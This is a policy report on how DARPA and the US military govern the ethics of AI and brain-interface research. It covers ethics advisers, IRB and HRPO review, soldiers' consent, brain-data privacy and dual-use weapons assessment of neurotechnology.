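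Owen Daniels and Brian Williams, two analysts who worked on URSA's ethics, explained the method in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, published in War on the Rocks. They start with a legal rule and derive a technical requirement from it. Under international humanitarian law, for instance, soldiers must treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A machine that is unsure of someone's status must therefore check with a human operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm. The operator needs time to consider the answer, so engineers must design the system to allow for that delay. If they learn about the rule only at the end, they may have built a machine that acts too fast for anyone to supervise.

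Daniels and Williams also wanted developers to keep a separate, jargon-free record of ethical and legal risks. They noted that too little research had examined how reliably AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior in images, a serious gap for a drone meant to help spot threats. But DARPA paid for their work, and they offered the rule about unknown persons as an illustration, without claiming that it had changed URSA's design.

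Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was one of URSA's advisers. He told Defense One that early advice can affect how a technology develops. He was comfortable with machines that gave people facts but less so with machines that made judgments about them. Root agreed that people should decide who was a threat.

Root also said of the finished system that "we know it will be far more ethical," but nobody could know that yet, because field tests were not due until fiscal 2021 and he was unsure that the technology would work. People could come to accept the existence of a panel in place of evidence about the machine. To his credit, Root wanted the field tests partly to find out where the team's ethical expectations had been wrong.

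### An abandoned experiment

The best evidence that ethics advisers changed a DARPA project comes from Rebecca Crootof's account in the podcast *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). Crootof, a law professor, became the agency's first ELSI visiting scholar in 2024. She had previously served on an ethics working group for a DARPA program that she did not name.

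Without telling the group, DARPA had planned to compare one track of the program that would use the group's recommendations with another that would not. It dropped the comparison because the contractors wanted the recommendations in both tracks. They regarded each one as "a good engineering thing" that would improve the technology. According to Crootof, the team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all its technical targets and go on to the next phase.

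If Crootof's account is right, the advisers caused a redesign, which was a mild constraint because the contractors were free to refuse and had no wish to. She gave no example of a recommendation, so it is unclear how much the designs changed. It is also unclear whether the advice made the winning team successful. A well-run team might have met its targets anyway and also had more time to act on suggestions. The abandoned comparison could have helped settle this.

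Her story also leaves out the harder case, in which ethical advice makes a product slower, more expensive or less useful to the military. Engineers have good reason to accept a suggestion that makes a drone more reliable, but much less reason to accept one that would stop the army from using it in a crowded city.

### Reviewing every new program

DARPA was still asking outsiders how to handle the ethics of new technology when it issued its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), a request for information that covered neurotechnology, AI and many other fields. Its eight topics included how to build technology that meets ethical and legal standards, and whether an ethics process from one field would work in another. Respondents could submit up to four pages, without pay, and DARPA did not promise to acknowledge their answers or give them feedback.

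Crootof's job was to create a process for the whole agency. DARPA starts about 50 programs a year (*Introducing ELSI*, 2024), so she trained outside experts to help. She told Frazier and colleagues that each program in formation would have at least one conversation with an adviser, and that the participants would document it in writing.

The adviser first learns what problem the program is meant to solve and how, then discusses what might come up during the research. A team building a medical wearable, for example, will eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and should plan for it early. Next, they assume the program succeeds completely and ask who will use the result, who could be harmed by it, and who will feel threatened. For the longer term, they ask how adversaries might respond and what training users will need.

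The adviser ends with recommendations, such as consulting the agency's lawyers, bringing in people the technology would affect, or changing how the program defines success. Crootof suggested that DARPA could sometimes make a low price a technical target, so that more people could afford the result. That would give an ethical aim the same force as any other milestone.

For a brain-interface program, a conversation like this would cover much of what the TNT teams ran out of time to discuss. It would take place before DARPA chose the program's teams and would leave a written record inside the agency. But the recommendations would not bind the manager, and Crootof herself said the process would fail if people treated it as a worksheet to fill in and forget.

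An interviewer asked Crootof whether ethics review came early enough to stop DARPA from starting a program. The example was a $78 million effort to build more efficient AI chips, which might encourage an arms race. Crootof answered that the discussion should weigh the added benefits and risks against what others were already doing, and that staying out also had consequences. She did not mention any program that DARPA had decided against.

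DARPA planned to continue the post. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) invited applications for a 2025 scholar, and Crootof hoped for others in 2026 and 2027. The main text of the 2025 biology call had no ethics question, so any ethics review of the proposals would have taken place inside DARPA, where applicants couldn't see it.

### Trust or cover

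Crootof's experience supports the main argument for private advice, that it lets advisers in early. She spent most of her first six months on programs that DARPA had not yet approved and that she was not allowed to discuss. A manager with a half-formed idea will probably speak more freely to an adviser who can't publish it. Crootof tried not to be "the fun police," and found that managers either had an answer to her questions or started taking notes. If a panel published every objection, managers might consult it only after making up their minds.

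Critics can reply that secrecy also protects the agency. DARPA announced its panels but did not publish their objections, so it could get credit for seeking advice whether or not it followed any. Its podcast episode *Integrating ELSI* (DARPA, 2024) presented URSA, the gene-editing program Safe Genes and the AI program In the Moment as examples of successful ethics advice. An agency choosing its own examples is unlikely to pick one in which a manager overruled the panel.

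Defenders of confidentiality have a good case while a program is taking shape, but a weaker one once DARPA has announced it. The agency could then publish a short summary of the panel's advice and the manager's response, leaving out classified details. Managers could still reject the advice, but they would have to give a reason, and outsiders could begin to count how often panels changed anything.

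### When ethics is the research topic

Ethics is part of the research in some of DARPA's AI programs. In the Moment tries to identify the qualities that make people trust a human decision-maker in a difficult, fast-changing situation, then to measure how closely an algorithm matches them. ELSI advisers appeared with the program's manager, Patrick Shafto, and its research teams in a DARPA podcast about the work. A related program, ASIMOV, set out to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task would be for an autonomous system. Another program, which Crootof described to Frazier and colleagues, looks for "speed bumps" that would make people think more critically about a chatbot's answers.

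This research could be very useful to people who oversee military AI, but it is not oversight. A good measure of whether an algorithm makes the decisions a trusted medic would make could help a commander reject a bad system, but it could also give a contractor a score to advertise when selling one. The ethics advisers can improve the measure, but they have no say over who later relies on it. Crootof made the same point about DARPA as a whole. The agency can recommend rules for using a system or build in a way to record decisions, but it does not control how the armed forces use what it develops.

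### Advisers to AI companies

Frontier AI companies have also set up advisory bodies. Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025, whose members include former senators and former defense and intelligence officials. Such a council can explain to a company how the military works and which uses of a model would be dangerous.

But a company that takes cautious advice may lose a contract to a competitor, whereas DARPA can drop a risky project and spend the money on another. Because the model may already exist, the advisers could do the job Crootof described only if they saw proposed military uses before the company signed a contract.

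OpenAI has given one oversight body more power than that. In September 2024 it said that its board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members included a former head of the National Security Agency, could delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed. With that power, the committee does not have to persuade a manager. But its directors are also responsible for the company, and a release decision does not determine what a military customer may do with the model afterward.

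## Protecting research participants and obtaining consent

DARPA's ethics panels could only warn about an experiment, but the reviewers who protect research participants can stop one. A university team that wants to test a brain implant with DARPA's money needs approval from its own institutional review board (IRB), then from the Pentagon's human research protection official (HRPO), and usually from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All three consider how the study might affect its participants, but none decides how the military may later use the results.

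### The approvals an implant study needs

The team first writes a protocol, which sets out whom it will recruit, what it will do to them and what could go wrong. If the device could seriously injure someone, as nearly any brain implant could, the team or the manufacturer also asks the FDA for an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people. The FDA can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw its approval later. Studies of lower-risk devices generally need only the IRB's approval.

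The IRB can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it, and university leaders cannot approve a study that the board has rejected. DARPA requires full IRB approval before the HRPO can give its own. The HRPO then reads the whole package and may send the researchers comments. A flowchart from DARPA (2026) shows that any changes that need the IRB's approval go back to the board, and that the research begins only after the HRPO approves it.

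The HRPO's power comes from the contract. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *HRPO Information Sheet* (2026) explains to outside teams that the HRPO ends each review with a letter of concurrence or non-concurrence. The standard contract clause forbids a contractor to start research on people, or spend money on it, until the HRPO has accepted the IRB's approval. The Pentagon may also inspect the work, prohibit research that "presents unacceptable hazards" and order a contractor who breaks the rules to stop. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) lists further penalties, including ending the award and contacting the publishers of articles that cite the offending research.

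However, the HRPO can give only a non-binding opinion before officials make the award, and its official review must come afterward. The HRPO can therefore delay a winning team but has no formal part in choosing one.

| Reviewer | Main question | What it can refuse | What it does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Are the risks to participants reasonable, and is their consent sound? | The study, or any part of it | Whether the knowledge might cause harm later |
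| HRPO | Does the study follow the Pentagon's rules on human research? | Concurrence, without which the funded work on people cannot start | Whether the military should use the result |
| FDA | Is the device safe enough to test and, later, safe and effective enough to sell? | A trial of a high-risk device, or its sale | Military policy, or wearables sold without a medical claim |

### Why later uses fall outside the review

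Institutional review boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation on human research that many federal agencies share. Under the Pentagon's version, 32 CFR 219, boards should not count possible "long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. A board member could raise the fear that a memory implant would one day help interrogators, but the board could not properly reject the study for that reason.

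This limit is defensible because IRB members understand medical risk and consent, but few know much about weapons. If they could reject research because of its possible effects on policy, a hospital committee could block a treatment for paralysis because its members opposed a war. But somebody else then has to examine the military uses, and the HRPO only checks compliance with the rules that protect participants.

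The memory implant shows how a project's aims can move beyond what an IRB reviewed. When DARPA's first grant for it ran out, Elon Musk gave the researchers $1 million. Codon reports that the money was for human trials and, after that, for a device to improve memory in healthy adults. An IRB could review the trials in patients, but it would have no authority over the enhancement plan until someone proposed testing a device on healthy people, and then it could judge only that test.

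The FDA's authority also does not cover many military uses. According to the National Academies' *Brain-Machine and Related Neural Interface Technologies* (2023), a workshop summary, the FDA assesses whether an implanted interface is safe for the patient and effective for a particular use. It regulates a wearable device only if the developer claims a medical benefit. A developer that makes no such claim can sell the device without first showing that it is safe or effective, though consumer regulators can act if it later proves unsafe. A company could therefore sell an army a headset marketed as improving concentration without FDA review.

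### The abuses behind the rules

The Pentagon's rules follow the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote after journalists exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease progressed. The military also abused research subjects. In the 1950s, for example, the Army gave LSD to soldiers without telling them what it was.

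The Pentagon had a directive on human subjects by January 1983. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards in DoD-Supported Research* (2002) replaced it. The rules are now in DoD Instruction 3216.02, whose current version took effect in April 2020 and replaced one from November 2011. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* dates the latest change to July 25, 2025. The Air Force document reprints the full 2022 text, and the university's summary of the newer version contains the same main protections for service members.

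Congress bars the Pentagon from funding research on a person as an "experimental subject" unless that person gives informed consent in advance (section 980 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects*, 2011). A legal representative can consent instead only if the research is intended to benefit the subject. The Pentagon can waive advance consent only for research on a medical product the military needs, and only if the research may directly benefit the subject and complies with all other laws.

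The injury that makes someone a suitable participant in brain research can also make that person unable to consent. DARPA wanted its memory implants to help troops with brain injuries. If a sergeant's injury were so severe that she could not understand the study, her husband might be able to enroll her in a trial meant to restore her memory, but he could not enroll her in an experiment intended only to find out how memory works.

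These rules cover research, but some of the best-known harms to American troops came from other activities. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* quotes the defense writer Peter W. Singer, who doubted that the Pentagon's record with atomic tests, Agent Orange and Gulf War syndrome would reassure the first enhanced soldiers. Agent Orange and the Gulf War illnesses affected people who were serving in wars and had not volunteered for any study. The current Instruction excludes operational testing of equipment and "authorized operational activities," so it might not cover a similar exposure.

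### RAM and SUBNETS: patients who already had electrodes

The teams in DARPA's memory program (RAM) and psychiatric program (SUBNETS) avoided much of the consent problem by recruiting people who needed electrodes in their brains anyway. When drugs do not control someone's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or two to find where the seizures start. The patient spends much of that time in a hospital bed waiting for a seizure, and researchers can ask to use some of the wait for their studies.

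RAM researchers tested the hippocampal implant, first tried in rats, by showing patients an image and, after a short delay, asking them to pick it out from several others. The newsletter Codon reports an improvement of 36 or 37 percent. Dong Song, one of the researchers, told Codon that they eventually tested the implant in more than 40 patients, but that total covers years of work, not just the study that measured this improvement.

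A RAM team at the University of Pennsylvania got a smaller effect with a different method. It asked 25 patients to memorize lists of words. A computer used each patient's brain activity to predict when they were unlikely to remember a word, and stimulated the temporal cortex at those moments. Recall improved by about 15 percent.

The SUBNETS researchers also started with epilepsy patients, some of whom were depressed or anxious. At the University of California, San Francisco, they recorded brain activity in seven patients over several days and used it to predict changes in the patients' reported moods. They also stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, in 25 patients, without telling them when the current was on. Codon overstates the results by crediting this work with relieving "severe depression" in 25 people. Mood improved in the patients who had moderate to severe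 symptoms beforehand, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

Recruiting these patients greatly reduced the added risk. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Ethical Challenges of Human Research with Neural Devices*, which summarizes a paper in *JAMA Neurology*, lists six sources of risk in such studies: surgery, hardware, stimulation, the nature of research, privacy and security, and cost. The patients faced most of the surgical risk whether or not they joined. The RAM researchers also used a machine that the FDA had already accepted for research, and surgeons removed the electrodes after about two weeks. But the study added stimulation and the collection of brain data for research, so the IRB still had to decide whether the risks of both were reasonable.

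It is less clear how this recruitment affected voluntariness. Most importantly, epilepsy patients had no commanding officer involved in their decision. But a patient might find it hard to refuse a neurosurgeon who is also running the study, particularly the day before that surgeon operates on them. The *JAMA Neurology* paper recommended letting patients discuss the study with a different investigator and making clear that refusing would not affect their care.

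The researchers also learned less about the people DARPA most wanted to help. A healthy soldier, or one with a brain injury, may respond differently from someone with epilepsy, and surgeons choose electrode locations for medical reasons rather than research ones. Any later trial in soldiers would have to address the surgical risk and the pressure from superiors that these studies avoided.

### Delays and refusals on record

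It is easier to show that IRBs can refuse a study than to find cases where they did. IRBs rarely publish their decisions, and researchers who had to change a protocol usually publish only the final version. An IRB could have made a RAM team halve its stimulation strength without leaving any public record.

The routine effect of review on schedules is much better documented. DARPA told small companies that HRPO review could take three to six months (DARPA, 2024), and later lowered the estimate to one to three months (DARPA, 2026). It strongly recommends that these companies leave research on people until the second phase of a project and use the first to prepare their IRB paperwork. Companies plan their work around the review, so it is a real constraint. But harmless and dangerous studies face the same wait, so the delay doesn't show that reviewers catch the dangerous ones.

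The best-known refusal of a brain implant trial involved Neuralink, Elon Musk's private company. Reuters reported that in early 2022 the FDA rejected the company's first request to test its device in people. The agency's concerns included the battery, whether the implant's tiny wires might move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device safely. It allowed a trial in May 2023. The FDA had delayed human testing by more than a year for safety reasons, without having to consider how an army might use the implant.

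### Can a soldier refuse?

Formally, a soldier can refuse to take part in research, and the Instruction has several rules to make refusal possible. Superiors may not influence subordinates to join a study. They also may not attend the recruitment session or be present when a subordinate consents, though researchers can recruit them separately. If a study involves more than minimal risk and researchers recruit in a group, the IRB must appoint an ombudsperson from outside the research team. The ombudsperson attends the session, checks that the researchers describe participation as voluntary, and should be available to hear concerns.

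Under the Instruction, an IRB also may not use the dangers of military duty as the comparison when it decides whether a study poses only "minimal risk." It could not, for example, classify a brain stimulator study as minimal risk on the grounds that service members already face gunfire.

Other rules still involve the chain of command. A commander must approve a study before researchers can recruit from the unit. If taking part could affect a soldier's fitness for duty, the consent form must include a warning and advice to consult the command before joining. It must also list any risk of losing a security clearance. The command has good reason to know if a pilot might be unfit to fly next week. But a soldier who wants to keep an interest in a depression study private may have to choose between privacy and consulting the command as advised.

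An ombudsperson can prevent an officer from pressuring people in the room, but can do little if everyone already knows that the colonel strongly supports the project. Peer pressure may matter even more in elite units. One Army Special Forces officer predicted that soldiers would line up for a device that reduced stress in combat. If most of a team wants the device, a member who refuses may look unreliable.

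Soldiers have less freedom to refuse a device once it counts as medical care. Tennison and Moreno quote the view that military law requires soldiers to accept medical interventions that make them fit for duty, and that experimental treatments are "a harder case." Congress has partly addressed that case in section 1107 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires the military to notify troops before giving them an experimental drug and to record it in their medical files. Troops must normally consent, but the President can waive this requirement for a particular military operation. Section 1107 does not cover devices, so it does not settle what happens when a commander orders soldiers to wear an experimental stimulator.

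Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, reported in 2020 that some ethicists considered even noninvasive brain stimulation inappropriate for the military at that stage, because service members had limited autonomy and too little was known about the long-term risks. RAND suggested creating a way for service members to discuss harmful uses with their commanders or object to them. This could help after the research ends and the ombudsperson is gone, but only if service members could object without damaging their careers.

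### Stimulation that may alter judgment

Ordinary consent depends on participants being able to change their minds, and brain stimulation may interfere with that ability. Suppose a volunteer agrees to a month of stimulation and becomes unusually confident in the second week. If the researchers then ask whether she wants to continue and she says yes, they cannot easily tell whether she has thought it over or the device has made her less cautious.

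The *JAMA Neurology* paper describes effects on mood, personality and sense of self as "atypical" risks that are poorly understood and unpredictable. It recommends that researchers disclose these risks when they are reasonably foreseeable. This is difficult, partly because people value the same effect differently. Some patients feel that stimulation gives them more control over their lives, while others feel it takes control away.

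At the National Academies workshop, Ana Maiques, whose company makes a stimulation cap for epilepsy, pointed out that neither the FDA nor anyone else requires developers to collect this kind of information from patients, and that nobody tracks cases where a relative tells a patient, "You're acting weird, turn off the machine!" An IRB could fill part of this gap for a single study by requiring the team, for example, to interview a relative each week and to stop the stimulation for a day before asking the participant whether to continue. The pause would help only if the effects wore off within that day.

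The proposed test for accepting such risks is whether the possible benefit to the participant, together with the importance of the knowledge, justifies them. This is easier to apply to patients than to soldiers. Someone with severe depression might reasonably accept a small chance of a changed personality in return for relief, but a healthy soldier who hopes to learn a language faster has much less to gain.

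Soldiers may also have to answer for what they do under stimulation. In a case that became public in 2003, two American pilots in Afghanistan mistakenly killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight. The pilots had been taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine the military used against fatigue. The drug did not necessarily cause the mistake, but the case shows how hard it can be to assign blame. When a workshop participant asked whether patients would be responsible for crimes they committed while using a brain interface, Nita Farahany replied that courts typically discount claims that a brain condition affected a defendant's behavior.

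### Care after a trial, and after service

Because RAM used temporary electrodes, DARPA avoided the question of who is responsible for a permanent implant after a trial ends. A patient whose depression has lifted may need a new battery in five years, when the trial is over and the researchers have moved on. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative, no definitive ethical or regulatory framework settles this question. Trial funders do not always pay for maintenance or removal, and health insurers often refuse to cover experimental devices.

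The Pentagon's rules deal mainly with injuries. When the Pentagon only funds a study, researchers must tell participants whether treatment or compensation is available if the research injures them. When it conducts a riskier study itself, participants may be eligible for care at a military hospital. The Department of the Air Force generally limits this care for civilians to their time in the study, unless officials approve an extension, and does not pay compensation for research injuries. A dead implant battery may not count as an injury, although it could be just as serious for someone who depends on the device.

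Service members can use the military health system while they serve, but an implant may outlast a military career. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist who studies law and ethics in medicine, has argued that the government has a "huge responsibility" to follow people whose brain function it set out to change. The Department of Veterans Affairs already does something similar for its patients with pacemaker-type devices, whom it has required since 2020 to enroll in a national monitoring program. An experimental brain implant could be harder to support than a pacemaker, which doctors have used since the 1950s, because the company that made it might no longer exist and nobody else might make its parts.

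The *JAMA Neurology* paper called for researchers, funders and manufacturers to plan for this care before a study starts, and proposed a registry to track devices and their long-term effects. An IRB can ask who will pay for the battery and refuse to approve a study without a good answer, but it has no budget of its own to cover the cost if the promised money disappears.

### Who sees the brain data

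Consent forms for Pentagon-funded studies must also tell participants that Defense Department representatives may review their records. Inspectors need this access to check that researchers are following the rules, but it could worry soldiers, because the Department employs them and their brain recordings might suggest exhaustion or depression.

The rules are much stricter for genetic data. The Instruction treats the disclosure of service members' genomic data as a possible national security risk. Large genetic studies need a security review and a certificate of confidentiality, which restricts disclosure to people outside the research. For other studies, including those that record brain activity, researchers may request a certificate but do not automatically need one. The Instruction's 2022 text has a section on genomic data but no equivalent for brain data.

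The United States has few binding rules written specifically for neurotechnology. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* (Cabrera, Evereteze et al., 2025) found eight relevant policy documents from 2013 to April 2024, of which only Colorado's 2024 amendment protecting "neural data" was enforceable law. The search excluded general laws that can also apply to brain research, such as the Common Rule.

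AI makes brain data more revealing. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Air Force and the company Neurable are studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness. Some scientists worry that AI's ability to read mental states will develop faster than protections against misuse of the data. Participants in the study have consent forms and reviewers to protect them, but airmen later issued the headphones as standard equipment would not.

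### AI without research subjects

Most frontier AI models never go through this kind of review. Under the Instruction, a person can be a human subject without any physical contact if researchers use their identifiable private information. A Pentagon-funded project that trained a model on soldiers' medical files might therefore need approval. But when a company uses its own money to train a model, mostly on text from the internet, the Pentagon's HRPO has no role because the Pentagon is not funding or conducting the research.

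For research on people that involves AI tools, the Air Force now requires researchers to explain how they will follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The AFRL reviewers ask for this explanation in the protocol. This gives the principles some force, because a team that ignores them could fail to get the HRPO's concurrence. But a commander who gives troops an AI tool for everyday work does not need that concurrence.

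Whether the Instruction requires consent depends on why someone collects the information. Suppose a psychologist gives 40 intelligence analysts a chatbot to find out whether it makes people overconfident, and plans to publish the results. This is human research, so the psychologist needs the analysts' consent, and they can refuse. Now suppose their commander orders all 40 to use the same chatbot and surveys them only to help officials judge the program. The Instruction excludes this kind of evaluation from human research, so the commander doesn't need their consent, even though the chatbot could make them just as overconfident.

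The military can probably order troops to use an AI tool much as it can order them to use a new radio. Military law requires troops to obey lawful orders, and disliking a tool is not a defense. Troops can report problems to their superiors or an inspector general, and they benefit from any testing the military did beforehand. These protections may make the tool safer, but they do not give troops a right to opt out.

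People under AI-assisted surveillance or targeting do not consent either. Asking them would usually make no sense, so their protection has to come from limits on what the government may do. Americans have constitutional rights against unreasonable searches, and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies must follow additional rules when collecting information about them. Foreigners abroad have far less protection from US surveillance. In an armed conflict, the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm, whether or not they use AI.

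A prisoner's protections depend heavily on whether an activity counts as research. The Instruction bans research on detainees and prisoners of war, with an exception for some medical care. A scientist could not enroll a prisoner in a study of a lie-detecting headset, even if the prisoner agreed. But if an interrogation unit used a language model to look for lies in the prisoner's recorded answers as part of its authorized work, the research ban would not apply. The prisoner would have to rely on the laws of war and the rules for interrogation, and no IRB or HRPO would review the model's use.

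## Judging whether brain research could become a weapon

Institutional review boards are not allowed to weigh a study's later military uses, so someone else has to assess whether brain research could become a weapon. Bioethicists, scientific academies and research funders have proposed several ways to do this, but their proposals are clearer about what to ask than about who could stop the work if the risk were serious.

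### From a robotic arm to a fighter jet

Jan Scheuermann's case is a good test of these proposals because the harmless and worrying uses of her implant differed so little. The researchers kept the implant and replaced the robotic arm with a simulated F-35. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, said in February 2015 that a trained pilot thinks about moving a joystick, but Scheuermann thought about moving the plane itself.

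The flight showed that a method developed for paralyzed patients could steer a military aircraft with no change to the patient's implant. It did not show that a person flies a jet better with a brain implant than by hand, and an air force that wanted to copy it would have to persuade healthy pilots to have brain surgery. Anyone judging the weapon risk would have had to decide whether the result mattered despite these limits, and when to say so.

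### What the law counts as a weapon

Two treaties cover some of the weapons that brain research might produce. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the use of toxic chemicals in war, including those that incapacitate people only temporarily. *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012), a study of neuroscience and conflict by Britain's Royal Society, concluded that the biological convention would cover weapons made from the brain's own signaling chemicals. Tennison and Moreno pointed out in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* that drugging a suspect with the hormone oxytocin to lower their psychological defenses might violate the chemical convention.

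If an interrogator got the same effect by passing a current through the suspect's skull, neither convention would clearly apply, though other laws might. The Third Geneva Convention forbids captors to coerce prisoners of war into giving information, and the Royal Society group thought this ruled out brain stimulation as well as drugs. But that rule takes effect only when someone has both a prisoner and a working device, so it gives nobody a reason to examine the laboratory developing the device.

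The group found no treaty directly regulating weapons that disrupt the nervous system with directed energy, such as microwaves. General principles of the laws of war, such as the ban on unnecessary suffering, would still apply, but governments rarely use those principles to prohibit a new weapon without negotiating a specific treaty. The group suggested using the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was designed to let states add new protocols.

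Scheuermann's interface is even further from these treaties because it did not attack anyone's nervous system. It served as a joystick, and a lawyer assessing an armed jet would normally look at its missiles and how the pilot used them. In a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Mantellassi and Madziwa say that states would first have to decide whether such a capability is a weapon. They also warn against exaggerating the legal gap, since the two conventions are broad enough to cover any device that delivers a toxic chemical.

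The US policy on "dual-use research of concern" has a similar gap. According to Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, the government introduced that label to prevent malicious uses of life science research. The policy's 2012 version applied to experiments with 15 named pathogens and toxins, so it would not have covered Scheuermann's study, which involved none of them. Tennison and colleagues conclude that neurotechnologies fall outside both this policy and the two conventions. They also warn that restricting brain research could give countries and armed groups that ignore the restrictions an advantage over those that comply.

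### Testing a weapon claim against real conditions

The Royal Society's group, led by the pharmacologist Rod Flower, sorted military neuroscience by whether it was meant to improve one's own forces or impair the enemy's. It then asked whether each proposed use was technically feasible and whether it was legal. It relied mainly on published, unclassified work.

This approach worked best on so-called incapacitating agents, drugs meant to knock people out without killing them. In 2005 Czech researchers funded by their country's army presented drug combinations that produced "reversible immobilisation." They had given the drugs intravenously, in controlled doses, while monitoring each subject. Police or soldiers releasing a gas into a building could do none of this and would not know the age, weight or health of the people inside. Unconscious people can also choke before help arrives. When Russian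 special forces used such an agent to end the Moscow theater siege in 2002, 129 hostages died. The group concluded that nobody could make an absolutely safe incapacitating agent.

That finding was specific enough for governments to act on. The chemical convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and a few states seemed to be using this exception to develop incapacitating agents. The group asked the convention's members to settle whether the exception covered such agents at their 2013 review conference. The members took until December 2021 to decide that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. Many governments and scientists had pressed for this decision, so the Royal Society deserves only part of the credit. Still, warnings about neuroscience have rarely been followed by an international decision against a particular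 use.

The group was less specific about brain-computer interfaces. It warned that soldiers might use them to operate unmanned vehicles remotely or to aim weapons faster than by hand. It also reported a concern that the interfaces would make war crimes harder to prosecute by blurring the difference between thinking of an act and doing it. But none of its ten recommendations dealt specifically with interfaces. In the closest one, the group asked the British government to submit its military neuroscience priorities to ethical review and to be as open about them as possible.

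### Relying on scientists to notice

In 2012, Tennison and Moreno wanted neuroscientists to think about military uses of their work, whoever was paying for it, with support from advisory bodies and public debate. This approach makes the scientist the first assessor, but they did not offer a procedure for assessing a project. A scientist who foresees a harmful use can warn the public and lobby for limits, as nuclear scientists did before the test-ban treaties of the 1960s. Tennison and Moreno advised against breaking off relations with the military because they thought the same research might then continue in secret.

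One advantage of this approach is that scientists understand the work long before outsiders do. But many of them do not think of it as having military uses. Ulnicane found that lack of awareness was one of the main obstacles to governing such research, since scientific training often leaves out ethics and scientific careers seldom reward it. Scientists may also have little to gain from raising a concern that could cost their laboratory its grant.

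Margaret Kosal and Jonathan Huang surveyed more than 200 active cognitive neuroscientists for *Security implications and governance of cognitive neuroscience* (2015), asking about security uses of their field and researchers' role in governing them. Such a survey is useful for designing ethics training, but it records opinions about the field in general, and a neuroscientist who says researchers should prevent misuse may still not recognize a misuse of their own decoding software.

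*From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* (Ienca, Jotterand and Elger, 2018) proposes a "neurosecurity framework" that, in Ulnicane's summary, combines calibrated regulation with ethical guidelines and efforts to raise awareness among scientists. Regulation is the important addition to raising awareness, because a regulator could act on a bad finding even if the scientists disagreed. Someone would still have to pass the regulation and decide which devices are dangerous enough to cover. Covering every device that reads brain signals would slow treatments for paralysis, but covering only weapons would miss Scheuermann's implant.

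### Judging each use in its context

William Casebeer and James Giordano focused on how people use a technology. Casebeer proposed a framework for the ethics of neuroscience in national security in 2014, and Giordano expanded it in 2015 into a method for assessing and reducing risk. According to Tennison and colleagues, an assessor works through defined steps and questions to determine whether a particular use raises an ethical problem, and the context of that use is critical.

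Applied to Scheuermann's case, the method would assess the arm and the aircraft separately. For the arm, an assessor would ask what the implant could do, whether it helped her and what risks it posed to her. For the F-35, the assessor would also ask whether a brain interface gives a pilot any real advantage in combat and whether it can tell an intention to fire from a passing thought about firing. If it cannot, the assessor would need to ask who is responsible for a missile fired by mistake.

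Tennison and colleagues add the traditional ethics of war, which asks whether there is good reason to fight and whether the means are acceptable. Some weapons are unacceptable in any war because of the kind of harm they do or because nobody can control their effects. An interface that fired a weapon in response to a stray thought might fail the test of control, but one that only helped a pilot steer would probably pass.

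These are better questions than whether brain-computer interfaces are good or bad in general, but the method does not specify who should answer them. Tennison and colleagues ask which agency should be in charge, how it would choose its reviewers and whether military or civilian ethics should apply. A DARPA manager and a civilian bioethicist could use the same method and reach different conclusions about the F-35, and neither would have authority over the other.

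### The Human Brain Project's civilian-only rule

Between 2013 and 2023, the European Union spent roughly €400 million on the Human Brain Project, in which more than 500 scientists and engineers worked to model the brain and build computing tools for studying it. EU research funding rules required the work to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications." According to Ulnicane, applicants complete an ethics checklist and self-assessment that become part of the grant agreement, and the European Commission can enforce the resulting obligations through checks, reviews and audits.

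The rule allows more than its wording suggests. Military organizations can take part in a project, and researchers can develop tools that armies would find useful, as long as the research is clearly aimed at civilian uses. In the mid-1990s the Commission acknowledged that half the projects in its research program had a strong dual-use dimension. The EU now also funds defense research separately, so a laboratory could hold both kinds of grant and would have to keep the two lines of work apart.

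The rule's definition of dual use also comes from export law, which covers goods, software and technologies. A scientist studying how neurons store memories has nothing to export and may reasonably conclude that the question does not apply.

The project's own ethics team thought this was too narrow. In *The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), Tara Mahfoud and colleagues urged regulators to identify specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. The team used this idea as the basis for its 2018 opinion on "responsible dual use", which it spent several years preparing. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* reports that 2,289 people in 12 countries took part in the consultation through surveys and workshops.

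The opinion defined research as "of concern" if its uses in those four areas could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being, or if researchers had gone ahead without responsibly considering such uses. Under the second criterion, a team could be at fault for failing to think about misuse even if its work turned out to be harmless. That criterion is easier to check than a prediction, because a reviewer can ask to see what the team considered.

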